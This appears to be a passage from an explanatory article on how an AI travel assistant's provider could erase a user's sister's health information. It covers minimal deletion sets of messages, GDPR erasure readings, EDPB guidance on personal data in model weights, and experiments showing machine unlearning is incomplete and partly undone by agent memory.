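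Saleh and colleagues got a very different result with profiles in which an agent would have had to combine several pieces of information. After deletion, none of their eight ways of questioning the agent recovered the exact secret. They caution that the result depended on how they built the profiles and worded the questions, and doesn't show that agents can't combine information. A travel assistant's conversations are probably closer to those in MemCut, because a trip produces many practical messages about the same few people.

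### The smallest set of records to delete

The provider doesn't have to delete every message that hints at the diagnosis. Call a group of messages sufficient if together they reveal the secret but would no longer do so without any one of them. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret outright. A deletion *X* then works if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient group *S*.

The provider has to delete every message that states the secret and at least one message from every sufficient group. Zhang and colleagues call a set of supporting messages a cut if it contains at least one message from every such group, and they call the smallest cut the minimal cut.

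In Maria's case, any two of the pharmacy, drive and clinic messages form a sufficient group. Deleting only the pharmacy message would leave the other two, which are still a sufficient group, so the minimal cut is any two of the three messages.

Now suppose Maria also wrote that Ana's neurologist had moved an appointment. That gives a reader the same information as the clinic's address, so the new message forms one sufficient group with the pharmacy message and another with the drive. Deleting the pharmacy and clinic messages is no longer enough, because the drive and the neurologist message remain. Of the six possible pairs, only deleting the pharmacy message and the drive now breaks every group.

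Editing a record would often work as well as deleting it. If the software removed the drug's name and the reason for cancelling the car, Maria would still have a record of a pharmacy stop and a cancelled booking.

The minimal cut in MemCut averages three messages and never exceeds five, so a budget of ten deletions should have been ample. The software failed mainly because it searched for evidence by its similarity to the deletion request. The twenty candidates contained only about half of the supporting messages. The seven messages that mattered for the secret about the finance chief's wife ranked between 3rd and 141st, some of them below unrelated messages about a hotel and a street that shared the firm's name.

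Deleting more of the same candidates helped little. In a test on 144 of the secrets, removing all twenty candidates instead of ten lowered residual recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points, while choosing ten from a wider pool of sixty lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. The user also lost unrelated information through the deletions. In the three designs that write summaries or other derived memories, an average of only 3.6 of the ten messages the model chose supported the secret, across two of the models.

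Zhang and colleagues suggest following names instead, since every message in the finance chief example mentions a person or firm that the request refers to. They haven't tested this as a method of deletion. It looks practical for Ana, because the software could collect everything in Maria's account that mentions Ana or "my sister" for Maria or an employee to check. But it would miss a message that mentioned neither, such as a question about whether flashing lights at a concert are dangerous.

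### Whether the law requires deleting the trail

The three messages are already Ana's personal data, because they describe what she does. It is less clear whether her request to delete everything about her health covers a cancelled hire car.

On a broad reading of *Lindenapotheke*, data that supports a probable conclusion about someone's health is health data. If two messages together make Ana's epilepsy probable, a provider that keeps both would still be storing health data about her, with no Article 9 exception for doing so. The judgment concerned single orders, not remarks scattered over several weeks. But an agent's software routinely retrieves such remarks and puts them in one prompt, so combining them takes no special effort.

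On a narrow reading, Article 17 lets Ana have data erased but doesn't entitle her to make a fact impossible to work out. The provider would consider each record separately. It may still need the cancellation to settle a refund, for instance, even though another message gives an address. The broad reading also has no obvious limit. To apply it, the provider would have to search Maria's whole account for signs of epilepsy, processing more of Ana's health data in order to delete it.

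The EDPB's draft on anonymisation doesn't settle the question, because the Board expressly gives no guidance there on provisions that require erasure.

The two readings differ less in practice than in theory. The provider should delete the pharmacy message under either one, because it names a prescription medicine for Ana. By 20 May the sisters are back from Lisbon, so the provider has little reason of its own to keep the pick-up address or the reason for cancelling the car. Maria wants to keep the chat, but the provider can respect that by removing those details and keeping the rest.

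If a refund or a lawsuit requires one of the records, the broad reading is more convincing when a single model can search the store. The provider could comply by moving that record to its accounts department, where the assistant can't combine it with the others. Under either reading, the provider couldn't let the assistant infer the diagnosis again, because a new note that Ana probably has epilepsy would be new health data.

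### When a model holds personal data

If the provider trained a language model on Maria's chats before 20 May, the model's weights may also contain some trace of Ana's diagnosis. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it depends on the model and that authorities have to decide case by case.

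The Board reasons that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce it. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

1. extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
2. obtaining such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

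Both likelihoods have to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. A low average leak rate is therefore not enough if Ana's sentence is one of the few the model reproduces.

Some models can't be anonymous because of what they are for. The Board's examples include a model trained to imitate one person's voice. A small add-on model trained on Maria's memories to teach the assistant her preferences would also belong in this group. It would at least be easy to delete and retrain without the messages about Ana.

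For other models, the provider has to produce evidence. An authority would look at how the provider chose and filtered the training data, trained the model, and tested the result. The Board notes that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It expects different levels of testing for a model that anyone can use and one that only employees can use. An authority that isn't convinced by the documentation may find that the provider has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any training data from the model.

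France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in July 2025 that developers consider putting robust filters around a model to prevent it from processing personal data. It also announced a project called PANAME to build software that assesses whether a model processes personal data. Filters can stop the assistant from repeating a sentence, but the EDPB recognises that they may do nothing against someone who has a copy of the model.

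If training on the diagnosis was unlawful, Ana can request its deletion under Article 17, and an authority can order it even if she doesn't ask. According to the Board, an authority could also order the developer to erase the training dataset or the whole model if lesser measures won't work and the order is proportionate. The authority can weigh the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and the technical and financial feasibility. One sentence about Ana is unlikely to justify destroying a model that millions of people use. A company that had trained on thousands of users' medical remarks without a legal basis would have a much weaker case against such an order.

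### What unlearning can and can't remove

Developers can retrain a model from scratch without the disputed data, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. With machine unlearning, they instead adjust the finished model to try to get close to the same result. The Board lists such techniques among possible extra safeguards but doesn't say that using them amounts to erasure.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for making a model forget ten of the 200 invented authors it had learned about. The tests used two models with 8 billion parameters each, which had learned 4,000 questions and answers about the 200 authors.

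- **Gradient difference** trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely while continuing to train it on the other authors. It minimises −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain), where *L* is the model's error on each group.
- **KL minimisation** also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but it protects the rest by keeping the model's predictions about the other authors close to those of the original model.
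- **Negative preference optimisation** treats the unwanted answers as bad examples and makes them less likely than they were in a frozen copy of the original model.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: ten forgotten authors | Llama-3.1-8B: other authors | Qwen3-8B: ten forgotten authors | Qwen3-8B: other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
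| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |

Every method that removed a lot also damaged what the model knew about everyone else. KL minimisation left Llama almost unchanged but cut Qwen's score on the other 190 authors by more than half. Removal also varied by question type. After negative preference optimisation, Qwen's score on questions about the forgotten authors' names fell from 51.0 to 1.7, but its score on questions about their parents fell less, from 46.1 to 31.0. These figures come from only ten and twenty questions. The scores also measure wording, so a model with no knowledge of the authors might still earn some points by guessing in the right style.

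Lin and colleagues then gave the altered models a long-term memory, using mem0. Scores on the forgotten authors rose in five of six cases. The largest rise, from 16.8 to 30.1, was for Qwen after KL minimisation. The researchers conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed from the weights.

That is bound to happen if the memory contains the answer, but Lin and colleagues note in a figure caption that this memory held no record of the forgotten authors. The scores fit the caption better than the conclusion, because memory added an average of about 4 points across the six cases for the forgotten authors and 22 for the others, whose records it did contain. The smaller gain may have come from related text that prompted the model to use knowledge still in its weights, in which case unlearning had only hidden that knowledge. Or the model may have learned from examples to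 phrase its answers more like the correct ones. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Deleting a record from the store before anyone trains on it is far more reliable than making a model unlearn it later. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. Maria mentioned the epilepsy on 1 April and the requests arrived 49 days later, so a 60-day waiting period would have kept the sentence out of the model. Not training on users' memories at all would be even simpler.

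### Copies that other services hold

The provider must tell recipients about the erasure, but it can't delete anything from their systems. The assistant may have told the Lisbon hotel, or a booking agent with its own memory, about Ana's epilepsy. If the hotel keeps that information, Ana may have to send the hotel a separate erasure request.

A recipient that holds only coded data could argue that the data is anonymous in its hands. Under the reasoning of *EDPS v SRB*, Maria's provider would probably still have to notify such a recipient of the erasure, because the data is personal from the provider's perspective. The recipient itself might have no duty to erase anything. The EDPB doesn't address this case directly, but it says that a controller that makes data anonymous only for others must still meet all its own obligations.

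Deleted information can also come back. Suppose Maria receives the hotel's invoice by email in June, and it repeats the note about a guest with epilepsy. If the assistant can read her mailbox, it may store the diagnosis as a new fact, with no record linking it to the message erased in May. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access to private information "on an unprecedented scale", and that people who write to the user probably don't know about the agent.

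Lin and colleagues' definition of unlearning for agents includes this route, since it also covers facts that an agent finds again with its tools. Their experiment can't show how often this happens, because giving the models a search tool lowered their scores both on authors they were meant to forget and on authors they were meant to remember. Because an agent can find facts again, a provider that has agreed not to store health information about users' relatives should apply that rule to everything the agent reads, including emails and files.

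An agent can rebuild the deleted trail in the same way. The car hire company has a record of the cancellation, the pharmacy of the medicine and the clinic of the appointment, and each may have good reason to keep it. If all three send confirmations to Maria, an agent with access to her mailbox can combine them again.
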